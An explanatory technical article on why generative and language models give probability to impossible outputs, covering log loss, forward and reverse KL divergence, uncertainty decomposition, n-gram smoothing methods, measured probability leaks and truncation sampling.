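# Why generative models give probability to impossible outputs

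## What an impossible output is and why training tolerates it

A generative model is a program that learns a probability distribution from examples and produces new examples by drawing from that distribution. Language models generate text this way, and other generative models produce images, molecules or sequences of moves in a game. The examples come from a *data-generating process*, which is whatever produces the real data. For a collection of chess games, it is the rules of chess plus the habits of the players. The process has its own probability distribution, p, which usually nobody knows exactly. Training adjusts the model's distribution, q, to bring it closer to p.

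Trained models nearly always give some probability to outputs that the process they model could never produce, such as an illegal chess move, a nonexistent street, or the wrong birthday for someone. Much of this happens for two reasons. The standard training objective penalizes a model far more for leaving out a real output than for including an impossible one. Also, when a model cannot distinguish the real outcome from others, it gets its best score by spreading probability over all of them, including the impossible ones. Other causes include networks being too small to represent the rules or computing them incorrectly.

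### When an output counts as impossible

The *support* of a distribution is the set of outputs to which it gives more than zero probability. If S is the support of p, an *impossible output* is any output outside S. The model's *off-support mass* is the total probability that q gives to impossible outputs. It equals 1 − q(S), where q(S) is the total probability that q gives to outputs in S. In a large sample from the model, about that share of outputs will be impossible. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) applies the same definition one word at a time. The true support is the set of words that have some chance of coming next, given the text so far, and the probability the model gives to all other words is its probability of producing a bad continuation.

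The definition excludes almost nothing when applied strictly to ordinary text, because people misspell words, lose track of a sentence halfway through, paste things in the wrong place and quote one another's mistakes. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, defines the true probability of a passage as its relative frequency among all passages of the same length, and points out that an ungrammatical sequence then has a small but nonzero probability. A high probability means that a passage is typical, not that it is correct. Language models also give some probability to every string. A model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a vocabulary of roughly 50,000, and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. An exponential is never zero, so every token keeps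 some probability at every step. Comparing the two supports is pointless if both contain nearly every string.

Stating a threshold fixes the definition. An output counts as impossible if its true probability is below, say, one in a billion. Aboulalaâ estimates that there are about 10^470 conceivable hundred-token texts, and if a typical token has a one in ten chance of coming next, a good hundred-token passage has a probability of 10^−100. For text, the threshold should therefore apply to each next token given the tokens before it, because applying it to whole passages would classify virtually all long ones as impossible, including good ones.

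A domain with exact rules, such as a board game or a city's street map, is cleaner to study because p(x) is exactly 0 for impossible outputs and a short program can check any output. The arithmetic below assumes that p(x) is exactly 0 for these outputs.

### Log loss and the two KL divergences

*Log loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The loss is 0.69 nats if that probability was 1/2, 2.30 if it was 1/10, 6.91 if it was 1/1000, and infinite if it was zero.

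Maximum-likelihood training picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Because the logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum, this is the same as minimizing average log loss on the training data. *Principles of Maximum Likelihood and Generative Learning* (Fioretto, 2026) gives the example of a coin that lands heads three times in five tosses, for which the maximum-likelihood estimate of the chance of heads is 0.6. A language model's probability for a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so the loss on the passage is the sum of its token losses.

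The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the mismatch between two distributions, and it comes in two directions. The *forward KL divergence* averages over real data:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

The *reverse KL divergence* averages over the model's own outputs:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

Forward KL equals the model's expected log loss on real data, −Σ p(x) log q(x), minus the entropy of p, −Σ p(x) log p(x). The entropy depends only on the data-generating process, so a model that minimizes expected log loss also minimizes forward KL. Maximum-likelihood training approximates this by minimizing the average log loss on a finite sample from p.

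Neither divergence can be negative, and each is zero only when q equals p. Fioretto proves this using the concavity of the logarithm, which implies that the average of log(q/p) under p is at most the logarithm of the average of q/p. The average of q/p is the total probability that q gives to the support of p, which is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0.

Forward KL is infinite if the model gives zero probability to any real output, however rare, while reverse KL is infinite if the model gives any probability to an impossible one. Reverse KL would be the natural choice for suppressing impossible outputs, but computing it requires the true probability of each output the model generates, which nobody knows for text or photographs. Training with forward KL requires only real examples.

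Log loss is essentially the only scoring rule that is both *strictly proper* and *local*, as Aboulalaâ notes. A rule is strictly proper if only reporting the true distribution gives the best expected score. It is local if the score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Because log loss is local, each training step takes little computation, since it needs only one real example and the model's probability for it, but training steps never include an impossible output.

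### What off-support mass costs

The cost of off-support mass has an exact formula. Let q(x | S) = q(x) / q(S) be the distribution left after throwing away the model's impossible outputs and rescaling the rest to sum to one. For any real output, q(x) = q(S) · q(x | S), and so

log [p(x) / q(x)] = log [1 / q(S)] + log [p(x) / q(x | S)].

The first term on the right is the same for every x. Averaging over p gives

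KL(p‖q) = log [1 / q(S)] + KL(p ‖ q(· | S)).

Forward KL is thus the sum of a penalty for off-support mass and a penalty for getting the relative probabilities of real outputs wrong. In *Parity Supervision as a Driver of Generalization in Quantum Generative Modeling*, Baumann, Hein and colleagues (2026) use a finer version of this split to diagnose models that generate bit strings. They call the first penalty, log(1/q(S)), the support-leakage term.

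| Off-support mass | Charge in forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 2.30 |
| 99% | 4.61 |

Forward KL is much larger for a mistake of similar size in the other direction. Suppose a group of real outputs makes up 5% of the data, and a model gives each of them a millionth of its proper probability while getting everything else right. Forward KL is then about 0.64 nats, more than twelve times the value in the 5% row, where the model puts 5% of its probability on impossible outputs. As the fraction shrinks from a millionth towards zero, forward KL grows without limit.

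Forward KL penalizes probability on impossible outputs indirectly. Probabilities add up to one, so any probability the model gives to impossible outputs is missing from real ones, which raises the loss on real outputs by exactly log(1/q(S)). This increase is small when impossible outputs get 5% of the probability and still fairly small when they get 50%. Writers on the subject often understate this penalty. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, wrote that forward KL assigns an "extremely low cost" to fake-looking samples, and Aboulalaâ writes of "zero penalty" for model probability where the data have none. The second phrase is true only of individual terms in the sum, which are zero wherever p(x) is zero, whatever the model does.

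The penalty for giving probability to impossible outputs matters less when the rest of the loss is large. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) show this in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, with an argument they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. If an excellent image model is changed to output noise 99% of the time, the log-likelihood of a real image falls by at most log 100, or 4.61 nats. Yet log-likelihoods can differ between models by thousands of nats, even for colour images of only 32 by 32 pixels. The altered model could therefore beat a decent model on likelihood, because the penalty for outputting noise stays fixed while the rest of the loss grows with the size of the image.

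Text differs a little because errors can enter at every token. Aboulalaâ takes 3% as a plausible figure for the total probability that a language model gives to unsuitable tokens at one step. If all of that were off-support, it would add 0.03 nats per token. That is a little over 1% of the loss for a model averaging 2.30 nats per token, which is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Over 500 tokens, however, the chance of drawing no unsuitable token is 0.97^500, or about one in four million. A defect that barely changes the loss is therefore enough to spoil nearly every long sample, which is why deployed systems usually cut off the least probable tokens before sampling. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* treats this as a trade-off between removing bad continuations and keeping the real variety.

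Log loss also doesn't determine which impossible outputs get the mass. *Local Support Learning* (Ben-Kish, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to stop a language model losing old skills during further training, gives an example in which real data fall uniformly between 0 and 1. Two models each give that interval 90% of their probability. One spreads the remaining 10% between 2 and 6, and the other puts it between 7 and 8. The two have identical likelihood on any real dataset because, as the paper puts it, "likelihood fixes how much mass sits off the data, not where". The location must depend on something other than the loss, such as the architecture or the training algorithm. The difference can matter a lot to a user, since one model's stray 10% might be obvious gibberish and another's might be believable false dates.

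### Limited data and limited models

The asymmetry between forward and reverse KL would not matter for a learner with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent p. Both divergences reach their minimum of zero at q = p, and a model that matches p has no off-support mass. (A softmax cannot make that mass exactly zero, but it can make it arbitrarily small.) Fioretto notes that under mild conditions maximum likelihood converges on the true distribution as the data grow, if the model family is expressive enough. The asymmetry therefore cannot explain impossible outputs on its own. It affects which imperfect model training favors when something else keeps the model from matching p.

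An inflexible model is one such obstacle. Ben-Kish and colleagues mention a single bell curve fitted to two separate blocks of data. The curve still covers the empty gap between the blocks, no matter how many examples are added.

Finite data is the more general obstacle. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) notes that the objective on a finite training set does not distinguish among outputs outside that set. An unrestricted model would minimize it by reproducing only the training examples. The split derived above shows why. With the training set in place of S, the term log(1/q(S)) penalizes all probability outside the training set equally, whether it falls on impossible outputs or on real outputs that the sample missed. But a model that fully minimized this term would give zero probability to real outputs it had not seen, and its loss on fresh data would be infinite.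 *"Train classical, deploy quantum" requires rethinking generalization* (2026) states that forward KL is finite only if the model gives some probability to every valid string.

Suppose 1,000 outputs are conceivable, the process produces 100 of them equally often, and the training set contains 60 of those. The learner can't use the data to distinguish the 40 unseen real outputs from the 900 impossible ones, so it treats all 940 alike. Fresh data will fall among them 40% of the time, and a learner that knows this share minimizes expected log loss by giving them a total probability of 40%. But 900 of the 940 are impossible, so 38% of the model's total probability ends up off the support. Forward KL is 1.26 nats, of which 0.48 comes from off-support mass. The other 0.78 comes from giving the unseen real outputs too little weight relative to the seen ones, an error that Baumann and colleagues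 track as a separate term in their decomposition.

Real models do better than this learner because they generalize. They share parameters across examples, so evidence about one output changes the probability of others that resemble it. How much this helps depends on how well the model's built-in notion of resemblance suits the data. Baumann and colleagues trained five kinds of model on the same samples from a fully known distribution, and the models' average forward KL ranged from 0.385 to 1.80 nats. The model with the lowest KL had a training signal that matched the structure the researchers had built into the data.

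### A machine that repeats one digit and a ten-sided die

The learner in the made-up case spread its probability because it lacked the information to tell which unseen outputs were real. This is *epistemic uncertainty*, which more information or computation would remove. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from real variety in the data-generating process, and it remains however much information the model has. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin et al., 2024) illustrates the two with a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, so any uncertainty about the next word is epistemic. "Vänern is" has many natural continuations, so some uncertainty would remain even if the model had every fact about the lake.

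Suppose a machine prints the same digit from 0 to 9 forever, and an observer does not know which digit it is. The observer also has a fair ten-sided die with the same digits on its faces. For the first output of either one, the observer's best prediction is a probability of 1/10 for each digit, which gives a log loss of 2.30 nats.

The prediction for the die matches the real distribution exactly, with no off-support mass, because every face can come up. Its forward KL is therefore zero, and the whole 2.30 nats is the entropy of the die. If the machine always prints 7, nine tenths of the probability predicted for it lies on impossible digits. Since the machine's entropy is zero, the whole 2.30 nats is forward KL, equal to log(1/q(S)) with q(S) = 1/10.

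The prediction for the machine is still *calibrated*, meaning that events given a probability of, for example, 10% happen 10% of the time. Across many such machines with evenly distributed digits, the prediction gives 7 a probability of 1/10, and the digit is 7 for one machine in ten. Calibration is a property of the whole run of predictions, so it is compatible with 90% off-support mass on each machine. Aboulalaâ warns that training calibrates language models on which token comes next, so a well-calibrated model can still give high probability to a false statement if people often write it.

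The two devices call for different predictions from the second draw on. After a 7, the observer should be certain that the machine will print another 7, but should still give each digit a probability of 1/10 for the die. The machine can produce only ten pairs (00, 11, 22 and so on up to 99), and the observer should give each 1/10, while the die can produce all hundred, at 1/100 each. Total loss over two draws is 2.30 nats for the machine and 4.61 for the die. After a thousand draws, it is still 2.30 nats for the machine but about 2,303 for the die.

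Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) turned this into a training method in *Experts Don't Cheat*. They trained a model to predict two independent responses to the same question and let it "cheat" by looking at the first while predicting the second. Seeing the first response doesn't help a model that already predicts the true distribution, so the amount a model cheats measures its epistemic uncertainty. They proved that a model that uses the first response whenever it helps also supports valid confidence intervals for the true probabilities, and they tested the method on ambiguous images, synthetic language and navigation with a partial view. However, most datasets contain only one answer per question, and *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proves that training on such data yields only an estimate of total uncertainty. Dividing that total into epistemic and aleatoric parts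 requires paired answers or some assumption about the process that generates the data.

Text does contain some repetition, and a model can learn from it. Ahdritz and colleagues tested a setup much like the machine and the die. They trained a language model of about 100 million parameters on questions with one-bit answers. Half of the question types were fixed, meaning the answer was chosen at random once and then kept. The rest were resampled, with a new random answer each time. The first bit of the question marked which kind it was. In the examples they show, the trained model initially gave roughly equal probability to both answers for both kinds of question. The researchers then placed a copy of the question, with an answer, before the original. The model moved towards the supplied answer on fixed questions, whether or not that answer was correct, but its prediction did not change on resampled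 ones.

The same test on real text gave weaker results. The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's response to such hints to predict where a much larger LLaMA model would be confident. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the test scored about 0.7, against roughly 0.55 for a baseline that used only the small model's original uncertainty. It failed with Pythia, another family of models. Simple classifiers that read the small model's internal activations did much better, often scoring above 0.9. So the activations contain a good deal of information about which kind of uncertainty is present, even though a single next-token prediction does not reveal it.

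### Why the best prediction covers every live hypothesis

The observer's choice of 1/10 per digit follows from a general result. Suppose a predictor holds several hypotheses about the process. Hypothesis h has probability w(h) given the data so far, and if it is true, outcome y has probability p_h(y). The *posterior predictive distribution* is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions:

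m(y) = Σ_h w(h) p_h(y)

Now let the predictor announce any distribution q. Its expected log loss, by its own lights, averages over hypotheses and then over outcomes:

Σ_h w(h) Σ_y p_h(y) [−log q(y)] = −Σ_y m(y) log q(y)

The right-hand side equals the entropy of m plus KL(m‖q), by the identity that earlier linked log loss to forward KL. The entropy does not depend on q, and the divergence is zero when q = m and positive otherwise. Announcing m is therefore the only way to minimize expected log loss.

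Since m(y) is a sum of non-negative terms, it is positive exactly when at least one hypothesis with positive weight allows y. The support of the best prediction is therefore the union of the supports of all hypotheses with positive weight. If the true process is among them, the prediction covers every possible output, along with whatever the false hypotheses allow. Its off-support mass cannot exceed the total weight on false hypotheses. The digit machine reaches this limit, with a total weight of 9/10 on the nine wrong digits and 9/10 of the prediction on impossible outputs.

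The entropy of m is also the sum of two parts. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual hypotheses, and the epistemic part is the average of KL(p_h‖m). The total is 2.30 for both the die and the machine, but it is entirely aleatoric for the die and entirely epistemic for the machine. The epistemic part is the expected forward KL of a predictor that predicts as well as it can, and it is zero only when all the remaining hypotheses make the same prediction.

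Overstating confidence raises the expected loss. If the evidence supports 7 with probability 0.9 and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over the other nine digits, predicting those probabilities gives an expected loss of 0.54 nats. Assigning 0.99 to 7 cuts the off-support mass by a factor of ten if 7 is right, but raises the expected loss to 0.69 nats because the loss is larger in the one case in ten where 7 is wrong. Assigning probability 1 to 7 makes the expected loss infinite.

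*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) applies this result to language models that work out a task from examples in the prompt. When a short prompt fits several kinds of task, the best predictor weights each kind by its posterior probability, and should specialize only once the examples have made the task clear. On Zhao's account, training rewards a network for producing outputs close to those that Bayes' rule would give, and the network learns a fast approximation. It does not write down hypotheses and apply Bayes' rule to them. The theorem does not establish how good the approximation is, so that has to be tested empirically.

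Uncertainty forces a model to spread its probability only if the score is log loss or another strictly proper rule. Squared error on the probabilities would also lead to m, though its penalty for giving zero probability to an outcome that occurs is finite. A rule that counts only right and wrong answers would not lead to m. For the digit machine, always naming 7 scores one in ten, the same as any other strategy, and if one digit is even slightly more likely, the best strategy is to name it every time.

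The predicted probabilities also have to match the evidence, and later training can make them match it less well. Aboulalaâ observes that optimizing a model for responses people prefer concentrates its probability on fewer responses without making it correspondingly more accurate. Such a model may hedge less and be wrong more often than its probabilities suggest.

Finally, the predictor must have no way to abstain. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) remark in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant to an agent that has to make a prediction regardless. The observer is such an agent, because it must put probabilities on ten digits. If "I don't know yet" were an eleventh answer with its own tolerable score, the observer could give it for the machine's first digit and then predict the second with certainty.

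## Word sequences missing from the training text

Before neural networks, most language models were tables of word counts. An *n-gram* is a run of n words, and an n-gram model predicts each word from only the n − 1 words before it. In a bigram model, where n is 2, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the chance that "want" follows "I" is the number of times "I want" occurs in the training text divided by the number of times "I" occurs. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) calculates this estimate from 9,332 sentences that people addressed to an automated restaurant guide in Berkeley. "I" occurs 2,533 times and "I want" 827 times, so the estimate is 0.33.

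N-gram models are far weaker than neural models, but a reader can check their arithmetic by hand, including the steps that give probability to sequences nobody would write.

### Why raw counts fail

Most entries in a table of word pairs are zero. Jurafsky and Martin pick eight words that go well together, such as "eat", "chinese" and "lunch", and half of the 64 possible pairs still never occur. According to course material from Vassar College (2025), Shakespeare used 29,066 different words, which can form about 844 million pairs, but only about 300,000 of those pairs appear in his works. Raw counts therefore give 99.96% of the possible pairs a probability of zero.

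Some of those pairs are missing because English rules them out, and others because Shakespeare never used them, but the count is zero either way. If a new text contains even one pair of the second kind, the model's probability for the whole text is zero and its log loss is infinite. In a small example from the Vassar material, "denied the" comes before "allegations" three times in the training text, "reports" twice, and "claims" and "request" once each. The new text contains "denied the attack", which has a count of zero.

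Collecting more text reduces this problem only slowly. Thickstun points out in the lecture notes *Generative Modeling* that word frequencies follow a power law, with a long tail of rare words, so a sample of any size is likely to miss some of them. The usual remedy is *smoothing*, which moves some probability from sequences in the training text to sequences absent from it.

### Adding a little to every count

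The simplest kind of smoothing adds the same number, α, to every count. If a context occurred N times in training and the vocabulary has V words, the estimate for each next word is

(count + α) / (N + αV)

The αV in the denominator makes the estimates sum to one. The estimates are exactly the posterior predictive distribution for a particular prior.

Let θ₁, …, θ_V be the true probabilities of the V words after some context. A *symmetric Dirichlet prior* gives each possible list of probabilities a density proportional to

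θ₁^(α−1) · θ₂^(α−1) · … · θ_V^(α−1)

When α is 1, every exponent is zero, so all lists are equally likely. When α is far below 1, the prior favors lists in which a few words have nearly all the probability.

If word i followed the context c_i times, the observations have probability θ₁^c₁ · θ₂^c₂ · … · θ_V^c_V. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior, and the result is proportional to

θ₁^(c₁+α−1) · θ₂^(c₂+α−1) · … · θ_V^(c_V+α−1)

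This is another Dirichlet distribution, with a_i = c_i + α in place of α for word i. The predictive probability of word i is the average of θ_i under this posterior. Let A be the sum of all the a_i, which is N + αV. The normalizing constant of a Dirichlet density is made of gamma functions, and taking the average of θ_i raises a_i and A by one inside them. The average is therefore

[Γ(a_i + 1) / Γ(a_i)] · [Γ(A) / Γ(A + 1)] = a_i / A = (c_i + α) / (N + αV)

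because Γ(x + 1) = xΓ(x). With α = 1 this is Laplace's rule, or add-one smoothing.

An add-α model therefore distributes probability in the best possible way if the prior describes the language. But for any α above zero, the prior gives no weight to lists of word probabilities that contain an exact zero, so the model can lower an impossible word's probability as N grows but never reduce it to zero.

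Suppose a context occurs ten times in the training text, seven times before "cat" and three times before "dog", and the vocabulary has 1,000 words.

| α | "cat" | "dog" | All 998 unseen words | Each unseen word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw counts) | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 63.6% | 27.3% | 9.1% | 0.009% |
| 0.01 | 35% | 15% | 49.9% | 0.05% |
| 1 (Laplace's rule) | 0.8% | 0.4% | 98.8% | 0.1% |

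If "cat" and "dog" were the only words that could follow, the fourth column would be the model's off-support mass. Laplace's rule does so badly here because it in effect adds αV imaginary observations, spread evenly over the vocabulary. With α = 1, that means 1,000 imaginary observations against ten real ones. The prior also fits language poorly. It treats all lists of 1,000 probabilities as equally likely, and the largest probability in such a list averages only about 0.75%, so it is extremely unlikely under this prior that any word has a 70% chance of coming next.

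The ten observations are evidence for a small α. Averaged over the prior, they are about 15 trillion times more probable with α = 0.01 than with α = 1, and about 900 times more probable with α = 0.001 than with α = 0.01. Tuning α on data will therefore give a small value. Even then, the method works poorly for real text, according to an earlier draft of Jurafsky and Martin's chapter *N-gram Language Models*. In the restaurant data, adding one to every count lowers the estimated probability of "to" after "want" from 0.66 to 0.26.

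### Estimating the missing mass from words seen once

Alan Turing and Irving Good approached the problem differently at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. They estimated the *missing mass*, which is the total true probability of everything that did not appear in the sample. The Good–Turing estimate is the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once:

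missing mass ≈ (number of items seen once) / n

The Good–Turing estimate is the share of the n observations whose item occurs only once in the sample. Removing such an observation leaves no other instance of its item, so the estimate is also the share of observations that are new compared with the other n − 1. Its expected value is therefore exactly the expected missing mass after n − 1 observations.

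After "denied the", two of the seven observations are words seen only once, so the estimate is 2/7, or 29%. In the "cat" and "dog" example, no word occurs just once, so the estimate is zero, whereas Laplace's rule gave 98.8% from the same ten observations.

Neither answer is believable. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) warns against giving unseen symbols a probability of zero. Ten observations are too few to justify a zero, because even if other words had a total probability of 26%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none of them in ten draws. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case squared error of the Good–Turing estimate at about 0.61/n for n observations, which means a typical error of roughly 25 percentage points when n is ten.

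However, Good–Turing uses evidence that add-α smoothing ignores. If the ten observations had been ten different words, the Good–Turing estimate would rise from 0 to 100%, because a context that keeps producing new words will probably produce more. The add-one estimate would fall only slightly, from 98.8% to 98.0%, since for a given α, N and V it depends only on how many words in the vocabulary are absent from the sample. Add-α estimates also depend on the size of the vocabulary, which Good–Turing doesn't use. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, α = 0.01 would give 99% to unseen words in the "cat" and "dog" example instead of about half, although the evidence is the same.

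Estimates of the missing mass therefore depend on assumptions as well as data. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* notes that no estimator can keep its error small relative to the true missing mass for every distribution, even with unlimited data. Theorists have since used the missing mass to bound factual errors in language models, but even an accurate estimate of it doesn't show which unseen items are real.

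### Choosing among unseen words

The older draft of *N-gram Language Models* reports a 1991 experiment in which Kenneth Church and William Gale counted word pairs in 22 million words of newswire, then again in another 22 million. Pairs that occurred four times in the first half occurred 3.23 times in the second, on average. Pairs that occurred once in the first half averaged 0.448 occurrences in the second, so their original count was more than double the later average. Pairs that never occurred in the first half averaged 0.000027 occurrences in the second, about 1/17,000 of the average for pairs seen once.

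The average unseen pair is very close to impossible, but a few unseen pairs do occur. N-gram modelers tried to predict which ones by using shorter contexts. *Interpolation* mixes the estimate for a pair with the overall frequency of its second word, so unseen pairs that end in a common word get more probability. The same draft shows how this can go wrong with the sentence "I can't see without my reading", where the next word is probably "glasses". "Kong" may be more frequent overall, but it nearly always follows "Hong". Kneser–Ney smoothing therefore counts how many different words come before each word, which favors "glasses".

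But even Kneser–Ney smoothing gives "reading Kong" some probability. In 2006, Mehryar Mohri and Brian Roark tried to identify "structural zeros", combinations that are missing because grammar excludes them, not just because the sample missed them. Most modelers settled for giving such combinations a small probability.

### Neural models as smoothed distributions

Neural networks replaced these hand-made rules with learned similarity. If "house" has appeared in a certain context, a network can raise the probability of "home" there, even if "home" never appeared in that context in the training text.

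The softmax at the end of the network rules out exact zeros. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) derives the softmax as the distribution over tokens that maximizes average score plus a multiple of entropy. The slope of the entropy term is infinite at a probability of zero, so giving an unused token a small enough amount of probability always increases the total. Some proposed replacements for the softmax allow exact zeros, but they can produce the same infinite losses as raw counts.

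A token whose score is 30 below the highest score gets only about one ten-trillionth of the top token's probability, so the softmax doesn't explain why impossible tokens get enough probability to notice. If they get much more than that fraction, training has not pushed their scores down that far.

In 2022 John Hewitt, Christopher Manning and Percy Liang proposed a simple account of the leftover probability in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*. They treated a neural model's next-word distribution as a mixture:

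q = λp + (1 − λ)u

Here p is the true distribution, u is a nearly uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. The reason they gave also applies to n-grams. Under log loss, a model that can't distinguish impossible words from possible ones has to give some probability to all of them. They also suggested that training on each text only once, as is usual, encourages this because every training step then uses text that is new to the model.

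They called the mixture an idealization and used 5-gram models to show how it affects samples. Without smoothing, a 5-gram model produced fairly coherent text about the flight controller of a small drone. With uniform smoothing, it began a passage about a skin disorder, then produced a string of unrelated words, surnames and fragments. This started when the model drew a word to which the unsmoothed model gave zero probability. The resulting four-word context had never occurred in training, so the model drew the next word from the uniform part alone, which produced another random word and another unknown context.

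A neural model can often produce a sensible continuation after a strange word because it generalizes across contexts. But its training objective does not require this, since every training context comes from real text.

### How small leaks add up

Even a probability far smaller than Aboulalaâ's 3% per token can make an impossible word likely in a long text. Suppose a model gives 0.1% of its probability to impossible words at every step. The chance that a 1,000-word sample contains none of them is 0.999^1000, or 37%, so the chance of at least one is 63%. The calculation holds even if the steps aren't independent, as long as impossible words get 0.1% after every valid beginning, because each factor is the chance of another valid word given that all the words so far were valid.

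If a model gives impossible words a small total probability ε at each step, the chance of generating at least one in T words is about 1 − e^(−εT). Keeping that chance below 1% over 1,000 words would require an ε of about one in 100,000. But reducing ε from one in 1,000 to that level would lower the training loss by only 0.001 nats per word.

### Smoothing inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, networks that use an operation called attention to combine information from earlier positions in a text. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) found in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* that transformers can learn add-α smoothing. They trained transformers on artificial sequences in which each token depends on a fixed number of tokens before it. They drew new next-token probabilities for every sequence, so a model could not memorize them and had to estimate them from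 the sequence itself. In one version of the task, they drew the probabilities for each context independently from a Dirichlet distribution. The best possible prediction is then the add-α formula, with counts taken from the sequence so far.

The part of the network that does this work is an *induction head*. It consists of two attention layers that find earlier occurrences of the current context and copy the tokens that followed them. Earlier analyses had treated induction heads as simple counters, which would give zero to any token that had not yet followed the context. D'Angelo and colleagues showed that a special start token, which many models place before every text, can prevent this. Attention to the start token adds an equal vote for every token in the vocabulary. If each earlier occurrence of the context has weight 1 and the start token has weight w, the prediction is

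(count + w/V) / (N + w)

This is add-α smoothing with α = w/V. In the "cat" and "dog" example, w = 10 would be the same as α = 0.01 and would give unseen words about half the probability.

The same circuit can also count partial matches, giving them weights that grow exponentially with the number of matching tokens. This resembles interpolating longer and shorter n-grams. Transformers trained without a start token relied on partial matches. Those trained with one matched the best add-α predictor when contexts were unrelated, and combined the two methods when contexts with the same recent tokens had similar continuations.

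The researchers chose artificial data for which smoothing was the right strategy, so the experiments don't show how much of the probability a large language model gives to impossible outputs comes from this circuit. But these small models learned to smooth in response to uncertainty, and how much they smoothed depended on the evidence in the sequence.

### Measured leaks

Researchers have measured how much probability models give to tokens that are impossible by definition. In *Using Prosody to Predict Syntactic Structure*, Min, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) trained models to write out the grammatical structure of sentences as a string of brackets and labels. Only 66 tokens were legal, but the models kept an existing language model's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. For each model, the researchers averaged the probability on illegal tokens over all prediction steps in 1,000 sentences.

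Two models that predicted full structures without access to the words or any features of the speech gave illegal tokens a large share of their probability, 15.7% for the one trained on audiobooks and 11.7% for the one trained on conversations. For the other models the share was between 0.07% and 1.3%, except when the structures consisted of brackets alone, where it was at most 0.001%.

A large vocabulary cannot explain the two high figures, because the other models had the same one. Hedging does not seem a good explanation either. The audiobook model's training text had about three million tokens and none were illegal, so the Good–Turing estimate for illegal tokens would be practically zero. The leak also increased the loss. If the averages hold on real sentence structures, it added log(1/q(S)), which is at least 0.17 nats per step for the audiobook model and at least 0.12 for the conversation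 model, out of a total loss of about 0.6. The models had probably not finished learning which tokens were legal, although Min and colleagues did not test this.

Large language models give much less probability to impossible outputs in a comparable test. A tokenizer splits any given text into tokens in exactly one way, so many token sequences never occur in training, even though they spell ordinary text. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a sequence invalid if turning it into text and tokenizing that text again gives a different sequence. For OLMo2, an openly available language model, " world" with its leading space is a single token, so the tokenizer never produces " wor" followed by "ld". After "Hello", the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo2 gives " world" a probability of about 3%. After "Hello" and " wor", it gives "ld" a probability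 of only about 0.05%, although a human reader would expect "ld".

To measure the leak of probability to invalid next tokens, Hayase and colleagues removed those tokens, rescaled the probabilities of the rest and recorded how much the loss fell. The drop equals the average of log(1/q(S)), where S is the set of valid next tokens and q(S) is the total probability the model gave them before rescaling.

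| Model | Loss (nats per byte) | Part due to invalid tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 1 billion parameters | 1.0561 | 0.00029 |
| OLMo2, 7 billion parameters | 0.7923 | 0.00021 |

The larger model gives less probability to invalid tokens, but its total loss is also lower. Invalid tokens account for 0.028% of the loss in the small model and 0.026% in the large one, so the loss from invalid tokens fell only slightly faster than the total loss.

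These small rates add up over a text. If the models produced invalid tokens at the same rate while generating, about 25% of 1,000-byte samples from the smaller model would contain at least one, as would about 19% from the larger model. This may help explain a disagreement that Hayase and colleagues mention. A 2023 study found that invalid sequences make up a negligible share of a model's probability, but two later studies found the opposite. A reader would rarely notice an invalid sequence, because it can spell normal text.

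### Cutting off the tail, and what it costs

*Truncation* removes the least probable tokens before sampling and rescales the probabilities that remain. It has two standard forms. *Top-k* sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. *Top-p* sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the most probable tokens, in descending order, until their total probability reaches p, often 0.9 or 0.95.

The gains were large for early models. Hewitt and his co-authors compared methods on GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019, using an automatic score of how closely generated text resembles human text, where 1 is perfect. Top-p raised the score from 0.59 to 0.88 for the smallest GPT-2 and from 0.88 to 0.94 for the largest.

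Top-k and top-p both make predictable mistakes. Top-k keeps the same number of tokens whether one word is plausible or ten thousand are. Top-p can remove quite probable words when one word dominates. GPT-2 gave "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald", so top-p at 0.95 removed all other continuations. This strictness can also be useful. When the prompt was a list of countries and their capitals, top-p allowed only the correct capital.

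*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* proposed a probability cutoff that varies with the entropy h of the model's prediction. The rule removes a word if its probability is below both a fixed threshold ε and √ε · e^(−h), where e^(−h) is the probability each word would have in a uniform distribution with the same entropy. With ε = 0.0009, the cutoff is 0.0009 when one word has nearly all the probability, 0.0003 when 100 words are equally likely, and 0.000003 when 10,000 are. In a comparison of long documents, human judges preferred this rule to top-p by 53% to 40%.

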